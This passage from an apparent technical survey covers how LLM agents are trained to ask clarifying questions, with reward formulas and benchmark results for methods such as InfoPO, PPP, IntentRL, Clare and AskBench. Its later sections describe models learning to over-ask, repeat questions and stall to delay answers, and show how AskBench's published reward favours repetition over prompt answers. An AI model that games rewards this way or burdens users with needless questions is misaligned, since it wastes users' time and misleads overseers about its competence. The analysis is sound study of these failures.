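where *s* is the spread of the outcome scores in the GRPO group, and β and *T* are constants. Kong and colleagues call this a variance gate. If every conversation has the same outcome, *s* is 0 and the weight is β/2. As the outcomes spread out, the weight falls.

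How far the weight falls depends on *T*. For outcomes between 0 and 1 and groups of five, *s* can't be much more than 0.5. On ColBench, with β = 0.3 and *T* = 0.5, the weight falls from 0.15 to about 0.08. On τ²-bench, with β = 0.1 and *T* = 0.05, it falls from 0.05 to almost zero, so the gate works almost like a switch there.

Ordinary GRPO learns nothing from five conversations that all end with the wrong ticket. Suppose a question about the city gained 1.10 nats in one of them, and the other four each contained one search that changed nothing. The average gain is 0.22 and the standard deviation is 0.44, so the question has an information advantage of +2 and each search has −0.5. Multiplying by the ColBench weight of 0.15 gives +0.30 and −0.075. The policy therefore learns to ask about the city more often, even from these failed conversations.

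The table gives results for Qwen3-4B. The last column averages all 13 scores from three benchmarks.

| Training | TravelGym | IntentionGym | ColBench tasks solved | τ²-bench retail tasks solved | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.277 | 1.660 | 15.3% | 22.5% | 0.326 |
| UserRL (outcomes only) | 0.538 | 1.732 | 34.2% | 16.3% | 0.416 |
| Information gain only | 0.352 | 1.512 | 28.5% | 15.2% | 0.319 |
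| Both, without the gate | 0.548 | 1.765 | 37.2% | 19.8% | 0.425 |
| InfoPO | 0.589 | 1.862 | 43.9% | 24.4% | 0.481 |

InfoPO's average is about 16% higher than UserRL's, and its advantage was similar with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model (0.455 against 0.395). The comparison is somewhat unfair to UserRL, which was trained without its usual imitation stage. Without the gate, most of the improvement disappeared, partly because the policy shifted towards longer conversations with vaguer questions.

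Training with the information-gain reward alone was no better on average than no training. It helped on ColBench, where a guess is rarely right, but lowered the score on IntentionGym, which is designed to reward clarification. The larger model did improve with this reward alone, from 0.267 to 0.312, but still scored far below what it reached with both rewards.

Training with both rewards also changed when the policy asked questions. Early in training on UserGym, the gains were spread over the whole conversation. Later they were concentrated in the first few turns, which means the policy had learned to find out what it needed before acting, even though the reward doesn't explicitly favour early questions.

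### When nobody knows the right answer

A film recommender usually has no record of which film the user would have enjoyed most. Bai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Ask to Be Sure*, reward a question for making the model's recommendations more consistent. The program asks the model for its top five films several times. If *p* is the share of all the recommendations that go to a particular film, the uncertainty is the entropy

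*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

*H* is measured in bits because the logarithm has base 2. If five lists contain 25 different films, *H* is 4.64 bits. If all five lists contain the same five films, *H* is 2.32 bits. The reward for a question whose reply changed the lists from the first case to the second would be the difference, 2.32 bits. The version used in training also gives more weight to films near the top of each list.

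Bai and colleagues used the reward to choose the better reply in each DPO pair for a model with 1 billion parameters. They compared it with CollabLLM's reward, adapted to check whether the model recommended the right film, and used both rewards to label the same pairs of replies. In simulated conversations based on the INSPIRED dataset, the model found the right film 27.9% of the time with the entropy reward and 26.6% with the CollabLLM reward. On the larger ReDial dataset, it did so 31.6% and 30.0% of the time. Scoring the fall in entropy over the whole conversation instead of a single turn gave 27.0% on INSPIRED and 32.8% on ReDial.

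These gains are small, but the entropy reward achieved them without using information about which film was right. The measure seems weak in ordinary conversation, since entropy fell by only 0.04 bits per turn on average over 300 INSPIRED conversations between people.

Rewarding consistency instead of truth is also risky, because a model can become more certain of a wrong answer. Suppose a traveller wants to go to Maine, but the model misreads a reply and lowers its probability for Maine from 0.5 to 0.05. The entropy reward is +0.49 nats because the model is now more certain, while a reward based on the true goal would be −2.30. If a later reply corrects the mistake and brings the probability back to 0.5, the entropy reward is −0.49, so the most useful reply in the conversation is penalized.

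### Information that doesn't change the result

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object more generally that information gain does not measure whether the information improves the result, so it can favour questions that are irrelevant to the task. They add that it leaves out the user's time and the possibility that the user will correct a wrong answer without being asked.

They show that maximising expected information gain is a special case of their own rule, which compares the value of asking with the value of acting. The two agree if three conditions hold:

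- The reward for the final result is the logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to the user's true intention.
- Questions and answers cost nothing.
- Acting brings no new information, so the user can't correct the agent afterwards.

Under these conditions, the expected reward for acting now is −*H*, where *H* is the entropy of the agent's belief. The expected reward for acting after a question is minus the average entropy that remains, so asking raises the expected reward by exactly the expected information gain. But a flight ticket is either right or wrong, so the reward for booking one is not logarithmic.

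The travel agent could ask where the traveller wants to go, which seat they prefer, or whether the trip is for business. Seventy percent of travellers want Oregon, and the right ticket is worth 1. The traveller also has one of four equally likely seat preferences, and the right seat adds 0.02. Half of the travellers are on business trips, and 90% of them want Oregon, compared with 50% of the others.

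| Question | Expected information gain | Improvement in the expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Which seat? | 1.39 nats | 0.015 |
| Oregon or Maine? | 0.61 nats | 0.30 |
| Is this a business trip? | 0.10 nats | 0 |

Information gain scores the question about the seat higher than the question about the city. It also gives some credit to the question about business trips, although no answer would give the agent a reason to switch from Oregon.

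Information can also be useless because it comes too late. In one conversation that Deng and colleagues examined, a user wanted a cabin upgrade for up to $600, and it wasn't clear whether the limit applied to the upgrade or to the whole trip. The clarifier asked what the limit meant only after the agent had bought the upgrade. The reply gave the model more information about the goal, so the question could still earn a reward.

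The objection is sound in principle, but how much it matters in practice depends on the task. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared their method with a version that maximises information gain, using Llama-3.1-8B on ambiguous trivia. When the assistant's first answer was final, the original method's best setting scored 0.553 for correctness with 5.6 questions per conversation. The information version's best was 0.540 with 5.3 questions, and when allowed more questions, it asked 9.1 and scored 0.536. When users could correct the answer, the information version scored slightly higher at its best (0.577 against 0.569), but needed 6.9 questions and corrections instead of 3.6. Choosing questions by information gain therefore did more to waste the user's time than to reduce accuracy. The experiment involved no training. It also used a dataset in which nearly every hidden detail determines which answer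 is right, so irrelevant information was probably less of a problem than it would be in a travel booking.

CIGAsk avoids much of the problem by measuring information about the answer. If the seat doesn't affect the correct answer, a reply about seats shouldn't make that answer more probable. This works well for a figure in a financial table, but not for a travel plan, which has no single correct answer. Even when there is a single correct answer, the reward can differ from how much the reply helps. Raising the probability of the right answer from 0.001 to 0.01 earns 2.30 nats before clipping, although the policy will still almost certainly be wrong. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.8 earns only 0.69 nats, but probably changes the answer.

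CIGAsk and InfoPO also reward the final outcome, which collecting irrelevant facts does not improve. The results for information gain alone suggest that this outcome reward is essential. Adding the information reward gives individual turns credit sooner. Estimating the value of each question directly would avoid the objection, but that requires either many simulated continuations or a reliable model of how much the user cares about each possible mistake.

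Neither approach automatically accounts for the user's time. In the reward that Deng and colleagues use, silence scores 0 and a question that gets a helpful reply scores more. If a clarifier stays silent in three attempts and asks a question in the fourth, the reply might raise the probability of the goal from 0.97 to 0.99. The gain is only 0.02 nats, but dividing by the group's standard deviation turns it into an advantage of +1.73, the same as if the gain had been 2 nats. Their clarifier still learned to ask less, and they suggest this is because unnecessary exchanges add distracting text and make the goal slightly less probable. A developer who doesn't want to rely on that effect can subtract a fixed penalty for each question. With a penalty of 0.05, the same question would score −0.03, which is lower than the score for silence.

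## Training tool-using agents that can ask the user

At each step, an agent that books flights can search for flights, read the user's calendar, buy a ticket or ask the user a question. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) treats asking as one more tool, `ask_user`. The agent calls it with the text of a question, and the user's reply comes back as a search result would. Training methods for tool use can therefore cover questions with little change.

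Mistakes do more harm when an agent uses tools. If the ticket is non-refundable, a wrong one might be worth −1 to the user instead of 0. Booking Oregon at once is then worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while asking first is still worth 0.95, so the agent should ask unless it is at least 97.5% sure. A search changes nothing and takes none of the user's attention, so the agent should search first, ask about whatever it couldn't find, and only then buy the ticket.

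Results are also easier to check. A script can compare the final database with the correct one, or run tests on repaired code, so no language model has to judge whether a reply was helpful. But these checks cover only what the tools record, so an agent that buys the right ticket and tells the user the wrong departure time would still pass.

### One training episode

Suppose the request is "Book me a flight to Portland on Friday" and the hidden goal is Portland, Maine. A successful episode might go as follows.

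| Step | Action | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the user's profile | The home city is Chicago |
| 2 | Read Friday's calendar | No entries |
| 3 | Search for Friday flights from Chicago to "Portland" | One flight to Oregon and one to Maine |
| 4 | Ask which Portland the user means | The user says Maine |
| 5 | Buy the ticket to Maine | Confirmation |
| 6 | Tell the user about the booking | The user ends the conversation |

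After the last step, a program compares the bookings table with the correct one, which contains a single ticket from Chicago to Portland, Maine, on Friday. They match, so the episode scores 1, and the question gets no separate score.

Suppose GRPO samples eight episodes of this task. Two go as in the table. In five, the agent buys the ticket to Oregon right after the search, and in one it asks about the city but then keeps searching until it reaches the turn limit. The two successful episodes score 1 and get an advantage of +1.73, while the other six score 0 and get −0.58. The episode with no purchase therefore gets the same advantage as the five in which the agent bought a useless ticket, although the user would much rather have no ticket than a wrong one.

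The developer could teach that difference by scoring a wrong purchase as −1. The average then falls to −0.375, and the episode in which the agent bought nothing gets an advantage of +0.44. Training would make buying nothing more likely, so a penalty large enough to make the agent careful can also teach it not to buy at all.

The developer must also decide whether to check only the final state or every action. An agent that buys the Oregon ticket, cancels it and then buys the right one may end with the correct bookings, but the user has paid a cancellation fee.

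### MUA-RL: a simulated customer inside tool training

*MUA-RL* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained agents in almost exactly this way, using 165 retail and airline tasks from τ-bench, with a working database and GPT-4o as the customer. The agent had up to 30 turns and scored 1 if it completed the task and 0 otherwise. τ-bench's scoring also requires the agent to tell the customer certain facts, such as how many items are in stock, but *MUA-RL* dropped this requirement because it interfered with learning to use the tools.

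Before reinforcement learning, the models learned to imitate about 2,000 example conversations. The table shows the percentage of tasks that the largest model, Qwen3-32B, solved at each stage. The last column comes from a different benchmark, the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, and covers requests that leave out a value that a tool needs.

| Stage | τ²-bench retail | τ²-bench airline | τ²-bench telecom | Requests with a missing value |
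|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 50.2 | 23.5 | 24.8 | 20.0 |
| After imitation | 58.2 | 31.1 | 19.3 | 28.5 |
| After reinforcement learning | 67.3 | 45.4 | 28.3 | 30.0 |

The large gains are in retail and airline, the domains the model trained on. In telecom, which was new to it, the model gained only 3.5 points. It scored even higher on the original τ-bench, but the 165 tasks it trained on appear to be the ones researchers normally use for testing.

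On requests with a missing value, where a question should help most, nearly all the improvement came from imitation. Reinforcement learning added 1.5 points for this model and 3.5 for a 14-billion-parameter model, but lowered the score of an 8-billion-parameter model by 1.5. Episodes grew longer during training, to an average of 21–23 turns, but that count includes exchanges with the database. MUA-RL is therefore good evidence that an agent can learn to use tools while talking to a simulated customer, but weak evidence that it learns to ask better questions. Its reward also doesn't penalize questions, as long as the task succeeds.

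### PPP: a reward for sparing the user effort

Sun and colleagues do include the user's effort in the reward. Their method, PPP, is named after productivity, proactivity and personalization. It gives each attempt the sum of three scores:

- Task success, from 0 to 1.
- Effort. A question is low-effort if the full request, which only the simulated user has, contains the answer. It is medium-effort if the user has to think and then say "I don't know", and high-effort if the user would have to do some work, such as reading the code. An attempt gains 0.05 if all its questions are low-effort, and loses 0.1 for each medium-effort question and 0.5 for each high-effort one.
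- Preferences. Each simulated user has one of 20 preferences about the conversation, such as wanting no questions at all. An attempt gains 0.05 for full compliance and loses points for violations.

Asking which Portland the user means is low-effort. Asking for the airline's baggage rules is high-effort, and the agent could look them up itself.

A low-effort question isn't necessarily useful. If the full request mentions a detail that doesn't affect the result, asking about that detail still counts as low-effort and carries no penalty.

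The program also limits each total to between 0 and 1 when it computes the advantage. Bonuses therefore can't raise the score of a perfect attempt, though a single high-effort question still cuts it by about half. If an attempt fails completely, burdensome questions can't lower its score further. The bonuses matter when the task allows partial success, as in the main experiment, where the agent had to find which functions needed changing to fix a bug.

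For that experiment, the researchers made bug reports vaguer and trained Seed-OSS-36B, a 36-billion-parameter model. The table gives results on vague reports. "Low effort" is the percentage of sessions in which the agent asks no medium- or high-effort questions. A session doesn't count as low effort if the agent gives a wrong answer without asking anything.

| Training reward | Functions found (F1) | Low effort | Preference followed |
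|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 38.6 | 43.7 | 69.1 |
| Task success only | 56.8 | 42.5 | 57.4 |
| Task success and preferences | 53.4 | 37.8 | 94.2 |
| Task success and effort | 55.5 | 87.2 | 47.3 |
| All three (PPP) | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 |

Rewarding task success alone improved task performance as much as the full reward did. The other two scores changed how the agent treated the user, and each improved mainly what it measured. Without the effort score, the agent asked increasingly many medium- and high-effort questions during training. When the effort score was included, medium-effort questions became more common at first and then declined, which suggests that the agent learned to ask questions before it learned which ones to ask.

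The agent also went from asking about half of the vague reports to all of them, but it still seldom asked about complete ones, even though only one training request in 13 was complete. When Sun and colleagues had it repair the programs as well as find the functions, its success rate rose from 29% to about 36% on vague reports and fell slightly, from 55.8% to about 53%, on complete ones.

In a study, 33 people who could program gave the trained agent an average rating of 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the untrained model and 3.79 for GPT-5. The trained agent fixed 71% of the bugs and the untrained one 70%, so the higher rating probably reflects the conversation more than the result. The trained agent asked questions in 98% of sessions. Participants considered the number of questions about right 79% of the time, but some complained that the agent asked too many questions or generic ones, and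 that it got stuck in a loop when they didn't have a detail.

The trained agent also asked people more high-effort questions than the other two agents did, even though training penalized such questions. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated user's estimates of effort, which didn't quite match real effort. Participants could see the full bug report and the correct fix, so an ordinary user would probably have found the questions harder.

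### SAGE-Agent: questions about uncertain arguments

A tool call has a fixed form. The booking tool might need arguments for destination, date and seat type, each with a limited set of allowed values. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) uses this structure to choose questions. Its SAGE-Agent lists the tool calls that would fit the request and gives each a probability. If an argument is missing and has *n* possible values, each value gets 1/*n*.

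The value of a question is the expected increase in the probability of the best call. The agent subtracts a constant, λ, from this value for each time it has already asked about the same argument. A first question therefore has no penalty, a second about the same argument has a penalty of λ, and a third has a penalty of 2λ. The agent stops asking when the best remaining question is worth less than a set fraction of the probability of its best call.

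If only the city is missing, Oregon and Maine each have a probability of 1/2. The answer would raise the best call's probability to 1, so the question is worth 1/2. If the seat type is also missing and has four possible values, there are eight possible calls, each with a probability of 1/8. Asking about the city would raise the best call's probability to 1/4, a gain of 1/8, while asking about the seat would raise it to 1/2, a gain of 3/8.

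The agent would therefore ask about the seat first, just as it would if it maximised information gain. The calculation counts every wrong call as equally bad and leaves out that most travellers want Oregon. A developer could fix both problems by adding realistic probabilities and a penalty for each kind of mistake, but someone would have to supply those values.

SAGE-Agent itself needs no training. Suri and colleagues report that it covered 7–39% more of what ambiguous tasks required than other methods, and asked 1.5–2.7 times fewer questions. They tested it on a benchmark that also includes infeasible requests, such as ones with an invalid value. These requests leave nothing out, but the agent should still go back to the user instead of making the call.

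They also used the same measure of uncertainty to weight the reward in GRPO. On When2Call, which tests whether a model correctly chooses to call a tool, ask for more information or admit that no tool fits, accuracy rose from 36.5% to 65.2% for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 36.7% to 62.9% for a 7-billion-parameter model. These gains are large, but the test measures only the choice of action, not what happens after the user replies.

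### One policy or a separate asker

MUA-RL and PPP each train a single policy to ask, search and act. Deng and colleagues instead train a clarifier that works beside a frozen agent. They prompt it to reply with either "NO" or one short question, and tell it not to repeat earlier questions or ask for data that the tools can retrieve.

A separate asker takes less compute to train, works with agents whose weights the developer can't change, and doesn't affect the agent's other skills. It would avoid the small drop in performance that PPP caused on complete bug reports, for example. But a frozen agent can't learn to use the answers better, and that learning seemed to account for most of the improvement in STaR-GATE.

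An agent also needs a way to decide whether a question should go to the user. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, found that 89.1% of the cases of missing information in τ-bench concerned the environment, such as the state of an order, and only 10.9% concerned the user's wishes. In their method, a frozen model guesses the user's goal five times and predicts the agent's next action under each guess. If the guesses lead to different actions, as they would if the user might mean Oregon or Maine, the system asks the user. If the next action is uncertain even when the goal is fixed, perhaps because the Friday flight may be full, the system sends a question to a checker that can read the environment but not change it. Otherwise the agent acts. The same information-gain reward trains one small model to write both kinds of question. The reward tracks the probability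 of the true goal for questions to the user, and the probability of the next tool call in a reference solution for questions to the checker. It will therefore undervalue a check that leads to a different but equally good action.

With Qwen3-8B as the agent, this system solved 28.2% of τ-bench tasks, compared with 17.4% for the agent alone and 23.6% for the best earlier method. SAGE-Agent solved 21.1% in the same test. The system also raised the success rates of stronger agents, from 25.2% to 40.3% for Qwen3-32B and from 37.1% to 48.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

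However, much of this gain came from deciding when to ask and whom, and from having a checker, rather than from training. When Li and colleagues used an untrained Qwen3-8B as the question writer, the three agents reached 24.1%, 38.7% and 46.9%. With the trained question writer, a much smaller model (1.7 billion parameters), they scored between 1 and 4 points higher.

None of these studies compares a separate asker with a single policy under equal conditions, and comparing scores across studies can't show which works better. Untrained Qwen3-8B solved 40% of τ-bench's retail tasks in MUA-RL's tests but only 17% in Li and colleagues' tests, so the test setup affects scores more than most of the training methods do.

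### IntentRL: questions before a long research task

A research agent may spend half an hour reading the web before it delivers a report. It does nothing irreversible, but a misunderstanding at the start wastes the whole run. *IntentRL* trains a separate 7-billion-parameter model to ask the user questions first. Another model then turns the dialogue into a detailed request, and an ordinary research agent carries it out.

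The training data came from 50 requests in DeepResearch Bench, a benchmark with detailed grading criteria for each report. For each request, the researchers listed the user's hidden intentions, which included details they had removed from the request and preferences they inferred from the grading criteria. They then arranged questions about these intentions in a graph, because some questions make sense only after others. For a report on how a group of firms uses AI, for example, one question is whether the user cares more about the firms' products or their internal strategy. A question about training staff follows only if the user chooses strategy. The researchers followed different answers through the graphs to produce 371 example dialogues with 2,347 turns in total.

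Running the research after every possible question would take far too long, so the program scores each question directly. Let *c* be the similarity between the question and the closest intention that the model should be trying to uncover at that point. An embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers, computes the similarity. Let *f* be 1 if the message contains one question, 0.5 if it contains two, and 0 if it contains more. The reward is

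2*c* + *f* if the question breaks no rule, and −2 × penalty + *f* if it does.

A question is redundant if its similarity to the conversation so far is above 0.92, and irrelevant if its similarity to the user's hidden intentions is below 0.8. The penalty for a redundant question is 2 × (number of earlier redundant questions + 1), and the penalty for an irrelevant one is the number of earlier irrelevant questions. Questions that only restate the request receive a further penalty.

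| Message | Reward |
|---|---|
| One relevant question, *c* = 0.9 | 1.8 + 1 = 2.8 |
| Two relevant questions together, *c* = 0.9 | 1.8 + 0.5 = 2.3 |
| First irrelevant question, *c* = 0.5 | 1.0 + 1 = 2.0 |
| Second irrelevant question | −2 + 1 = −1 |
| First redundant question | −4 + 1 = −3 |
| Second redundant question | −8 + 1 = −7 |

The published formula does not penalize the first irrelevant question, which still earns a fairly high reward, but it penalizes a repeated question immediately.

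Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns only from the example dialogues, without the penalties. When it talked to a simulated user after this stage, its questions led to conversations unlike the examples, and it began to repeat itself and drift off topic. The second stage adds simulated conversations of this kind to the training data and applies the penalties. Without the penalties, the share of questions that matched a hidden intention fell from 36% to 13%, but the model's scores on the example dialogues stayed the same, so a test on fixed dialogues would not have shown the drop.

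The dialogue lasts nine rounds. The researchers chose this length because it gave the best reports, without accounting for the user's time. With three rounds, 43% of the questions matched a hidden intention, and together they uncovered 14% of the intentions. With nine rounds, 36% of the questions matched, and they uncovered 27% of the intentions. The six extra questions therefore produced about two more matches, and about six of the nine questions matched nothing. Twelve rounds uncovered little more and led to worse reports. The model doesn't learn to stop early when it has enough information.

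The main test used simplified versions of the other 50 requests in DeepResearch Bench, with four commercial research agents. The table shows overall report scores out of 100. The other methods include CollabLLM and the questions that Qwen's and OpenAI's products already ask.

| Research agent | No questions | Best other method | IntentRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 39.4 | 41.9 | 43.7 |
| Gemini | 39.4 | 43.7 | 45.3 |
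| OpenAI | 36.6 | 41.5 | 44.9 |
| Tavily | 39.4 | 41.1 | 42.1 |

IntentRL ranked first with all four agents, but the test favours it. Some of the hidden intentions come from the criteria used to grade the reports, so when a question uncovers one, the research agent learns what the report will be graded on. A real user's wishes may have little to do with those criteria. On Rigorous Bench, which was not used in training, IntentRL and CollabLLM scored within half a point of each other on report quality with every agent.

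The benefit was also smaller when the request was already detailed. On the original DeepResearch Bench requests, the score rose only from 45.2 to 46.8 when the agent asked questions first, and few users would want to answer nine questions for a gain that small.

### Clare: simulating the whole episode before using 3D tools

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify Before Executing*, built Clare, an agent that runs software for making and editing 3D models. These tools need exact file paths, formats and settings, but users say things like "reconstruct this object" and forget to include the image. Clare divides the work among four copies of Qwen3-8B. One, the Approver, decides whether to go ahead or ask for clarification. The other three summarise the conversation, write the code, and phrase the questions. Only the Approver is trained, so Clare learns when to ask and what is missing, but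 not how to word the question.

At each decision, the Approver writes eight candidates, each with a decision and a reason. The program removes duplicates and simulates each remaining candidate to the end of the episode, for up to eight turns. Clare therefore simulates further ahead than CollabLLM, but it seems to run only one simulation per candidate.

The reward is the share of the tool's settings that are correct in the final code, minus 0.1 for each turn. If the agent chooses the wrong type of task, that share counts as 0. Suppose a tool has four settings. An agent that acts immediately and gets two of them right scores 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. An agent that asks questions first and gets all four right on the third turn scores 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. If it takes six turns, it scores 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, the same as the agent that acted immediately.

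Every decision in the episode, including the early questions, receives this score. Partial credit makes the reward less sparse than a 1 or 0, but it can be misleading. If the file path is the only wrong setting, the attempt still earns 0.75 before the turn penalty, although the tool will crash.

Zhu and colleagues collected 3,000 training examples this way. They trained one version to imitate the best decisions and another with DPO on better and worse decisions. The test had 500 single-step and 120 multi-step tasks. Each task came with three flawed requests: one ambiguous, one with missing information, and one with a mistake, such as providing a photo when the tool needs a 3D file. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each system completed without error.

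| System | Ambiguous | Missing information | Mistake | All single-step | All multi-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best other single-step method | 37.6 | 19.2 | 16.4 | 24.4 | 6.4 |
| Clare, untrained | 45.8 | 41.0 | 59.0 | 48.6 | 27.2 |
| Clare, imitation | 49.0 | 52.0 | 66.8 | 55.9 | 42.2 |
| Clare, DPO | 60.0 | 59.4 | 61.8 | 60.4 | 43.3 |

On single-step tasks, dividing the work helped more than training did. Untrained Clare was 24 points ahead of the best other method, and DPO added 12 more. On multi-step tasks, training added 16. DPO lengthened episodes only slightly, by an average of 0.07 turns on single-step tasks (from 3.65) and 0.76 on multi-step tasks, so the Approver apparently learned to use its questions better rather than just ask more.

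DPO did worse than imitation when the user had made a mistake. Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training makes a model more agreeable and so less willing to contradict the user, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. In a travel agent, this weakness could matter as much as a failure to ask, such as when the user gives the airport code for the wrong Portland.

The simulated user may also make asking look more valuable than it is. Its instructions are to be vague and lazy for the first two turns, to withhold details until the agent asks for them, and to extend the conversation to at least four to six turns if possible. Some real users behave like this, but many would give the file path and the format together. Because all the test requests are flawed, the results can't show how often the trained Approver would delay a user whose request was already clear.

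## When training teaches a model to ask too much or delay its answer

When asking questions raises a model's reward in training, the model may learn to over-ask. It may question a user whose request was already clear, or ask again for something the user has already said. It may also stall by asking more questions to put off an answer or action that would affect its score.

| Behaviour | Example | How to measure it | Reward that encourages it |
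|---|---|---|---|
| Asking about a clear request | The user asks for a flight to Portland, Maine, and the agent asks which Portland | Share of clear requests that prompt a question | Credit for asking, with few clear requests in training |
| Asking again | The user says "Maine", and the agent later asks which state | Questions about something the user has already stated | Credit for naming a missing detail, even if the user has since supplied it |
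| Stalling | The agent has everything it needs but asks whether the trip is a holiday | Questions after the last necessary detail is known, and answers that come only at the turn limit | A bigger penalty for answering early than for asking another question |

### Counting unnecessary questions

How often a model asks questions on clear requests depends on what counts as a question. In *When to Ask, When to Answer*, a model plays a shopping assistant and must work out which item a customer means. An untrained 7-billion-parameter Qwen model asked a question in 51.9% of the cases that needed none, and failed to ask one in 73.9% of the ambiguous cases. However, most of its questions were offers to add an item to the cart or to help with something else. These offers may annoy a customer, but they aren't failed attempts at clarification.

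Repeated questions are easier to identify. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* counts a question as repeated if the model has already asked about the same thing or the user has already given the answer. The benchmark tests GPT-5.4 under three conditions: no special instructions, an instruction to ask when a request is ambiguous, and a longer prompt on when to ask and how precisely. The table gives averages per conversation for ambiguous trivia questions.

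| Prompt | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions (weighted) | Turns | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instructions | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 1.9 | 63.5% |
| Ask when ambiguous | 0.28 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 4.2 | 59.8% |
| Longer prompt | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 2.1 | 64.7% |

The short instruction prevented about one wrong assumption in every two conversations but added almost two repeated questions per conversation. It did much less harm in the task of drawing a chart from a table, where repeated questions rose only from 0.00 to 0.08 per conversation. The longer prompt was the best compromise, although its designers refined it using conversations from the same benchmarks. All the requests were ambiguous, so the test can't measure how any of the prompts would affect clear ones.

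For agents, Pu and colleagues have a language model check each LHAW transcript for repeated questions and for questions about details that the prompt still contains. The model also flags an agent that asks at least three questions that do little to help it finish the task, even if they all sound reasonable.

Measuring stalling requires a record of when the model had enough information to answer. RegretBench, a benchmark introduced in *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), keeps such a record. Each ambiguous request has a list of possible meanings and the details that distinguish them. A program matches each of the model's questions to one of these details and works out which meanings remain possible. The model scores 1 for identifying the right meaning and loses points for the text it writes and for unhelpful questions. It also loses points for asking after the meaning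 is clear and for reaching the limit of five questions without answering.

Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 both found the right meaning about 79% of the time, but Llama took 2.1 turns on average and scored 0.44 overall, while GPT-4.1 took 1.2 turns and scored 0.66. Success rate alone would miss this difference. K2-Think V2 found the right meaning 74% of the time but scored −4.24. It took 4.1 turns on average, but nearly all of the lost score came from the penalty for the length of its text, which was about twelve times as high per turn as GPT-4.1's. A score based on text length can therefore make a long-winded model look like one that asks too much.

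These counts don't explain why a model keeps asking questions. One way to find out would be to change the turn limit. If the model answers at the third turn when the limit is three and at the sixth when the limit is six, its timing probably depends on the limit rather than on the information it has gathered.

### When a question is worth its cost

The value-of-information rule becomes simple when a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Let *g* be the chance that the model's best guess is right, *a* the chance that it is right after asking, and *c* the cost of the question. Guessing is worth *g* and asking is worth *a* − *c*, so the model should ask if

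*a* − *g* > *c*

If the penalty for asking is 0.1 and the model is right 95% of the time after asking, the expected reward for asking is 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85.

| Chance that the guess is right | Value of guessing | Value of asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.85 | Ask |
| 85% | 0.85 | 0.85 | Either |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.85 | Guess |

In the last row, the question costs 0.1 and improves nothing. Even a reply that made the answer certain would add only 0.05.

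The same comparison determines when the model should stop asking. After one useful reply, its best guess might be right 95% of the time, which puts it in the last row, so it should answer. But it also has to account for what later questions could add, because a question about the city may help only once the model has the date too.

Penalizing wrong answers makes a question worth asking for a smaller gain in accuracy. *When to Ask, When to Answer* also deducts 0.1 per question but scores a wrong answer as −1, so asking increases the expected reward if it raises the chance of success by more than 5 percentage points. If the model is right 95% of the time after asking, it should ask whenever its guess is less than 90% likely to be right.

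### AskBench: a checklist for every question

Zhao and colleagues trained a model with a reward that differs greatly from this rule. Their benchmark, AskBench, starts from exam questions in medicine, mathematics and other subjects. A language model removes some details or makes them vague, then lists them as checkpoints. In one example, the original task is to diagnose a 65-year-old man with diabetes, high blood pressure and acute chest pain, based on his heart tracing. The incomplete version mentions only a patient with chest pain and a tracing. The checkpoints are his age, his medical history, the sudden onset of the pain, and the pattern on the tracing.

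A second set of questions keeps all the details but adds false claims. In one, the user says that the diabetes drug metformin works by stimulating insulin release, and asks why it rarely causes low blood sugar. Here the checkpoints are the false claims, each of which the model has to correct before it answers.

A larger model, with 30 billion parameters, plays the user and acts as judge. The tests allow three turns, and on the last one the model must answer. Zhao and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, one on incomplete questions and one on false claims. Each turn earns a reward:

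| When | What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before the last turn | Gives a final answer | −2.0 |
| Before the last turn | Asks a question that targets no checkpoint | −0.8 |
| Before the last turn | Asks about some of the checkpoints | 0.8 |
| Before the last turn | Asks about all of them | 1.0 |
| Last turn | Answers correctly | 1.0 |
| Last turn | Answers wrongly | −1.0 |
| Last turn | Is still asking | −2.0 |

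The penalty of −2.0 is meant to discourage the model from guessing when an exam question is missing details, but it doesn't depend on whether any details are still missing.

Suppose the model asks about all four checkpoints in its first turn and the user answers fully. The model then has all the information it needs and two turns left. The last column gives the total reward for the conversation, assuming the final answer is right.

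| Second turn | Reward for that turn | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Answer correctly | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| Ask something irrelevant, then answer | −0.8 | 1.2 |
| Ask again about one checkpoint, then answer | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| Ask again about all four, then answer | 1.0 | 3.0 |

The formula gives the most credit for repeating the whole first question and the least for answering promptly. Repetition earns full credit because the formula counts the checkpoints that the latest question mentions, even if the user has already addressed them.

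Zhao and colleagues don't specify how they combine the rewards for different turns, so adding them is only one possibility. Averaging them would give −0.5, 0.4, 0.93 and 1.0, which leaves the order unchanged. If each turn received only its own reward, answering would still come last.

The judge already records whether the conversation has covered every checkpoint, so the developer could easily fix the problem by applying the penalty of −2.0 only when it hasn't, and giving no credit for a checkpoint that the user has already covered. The training code may do something like this, but the published formula doesn't.

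Clear requests raise a similar problem. The description of the training mentions only incomplete questions and questions with false claims, so the model apparently never practised answering a clear request immediately. Adding clear requests to the training data wouldn't have helped on its own, because they have no checkpoints and an immediate answer would still earn −2.0. The developer would also have to change the reward.

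### What AskBench's training improved and what it made worse

The table compares the two trained models with the original. "Redundant" is the share of conversations in which the model asked at least one question after all checkpoints had been covered. The last two columns use vague and clear tasks from IN3.

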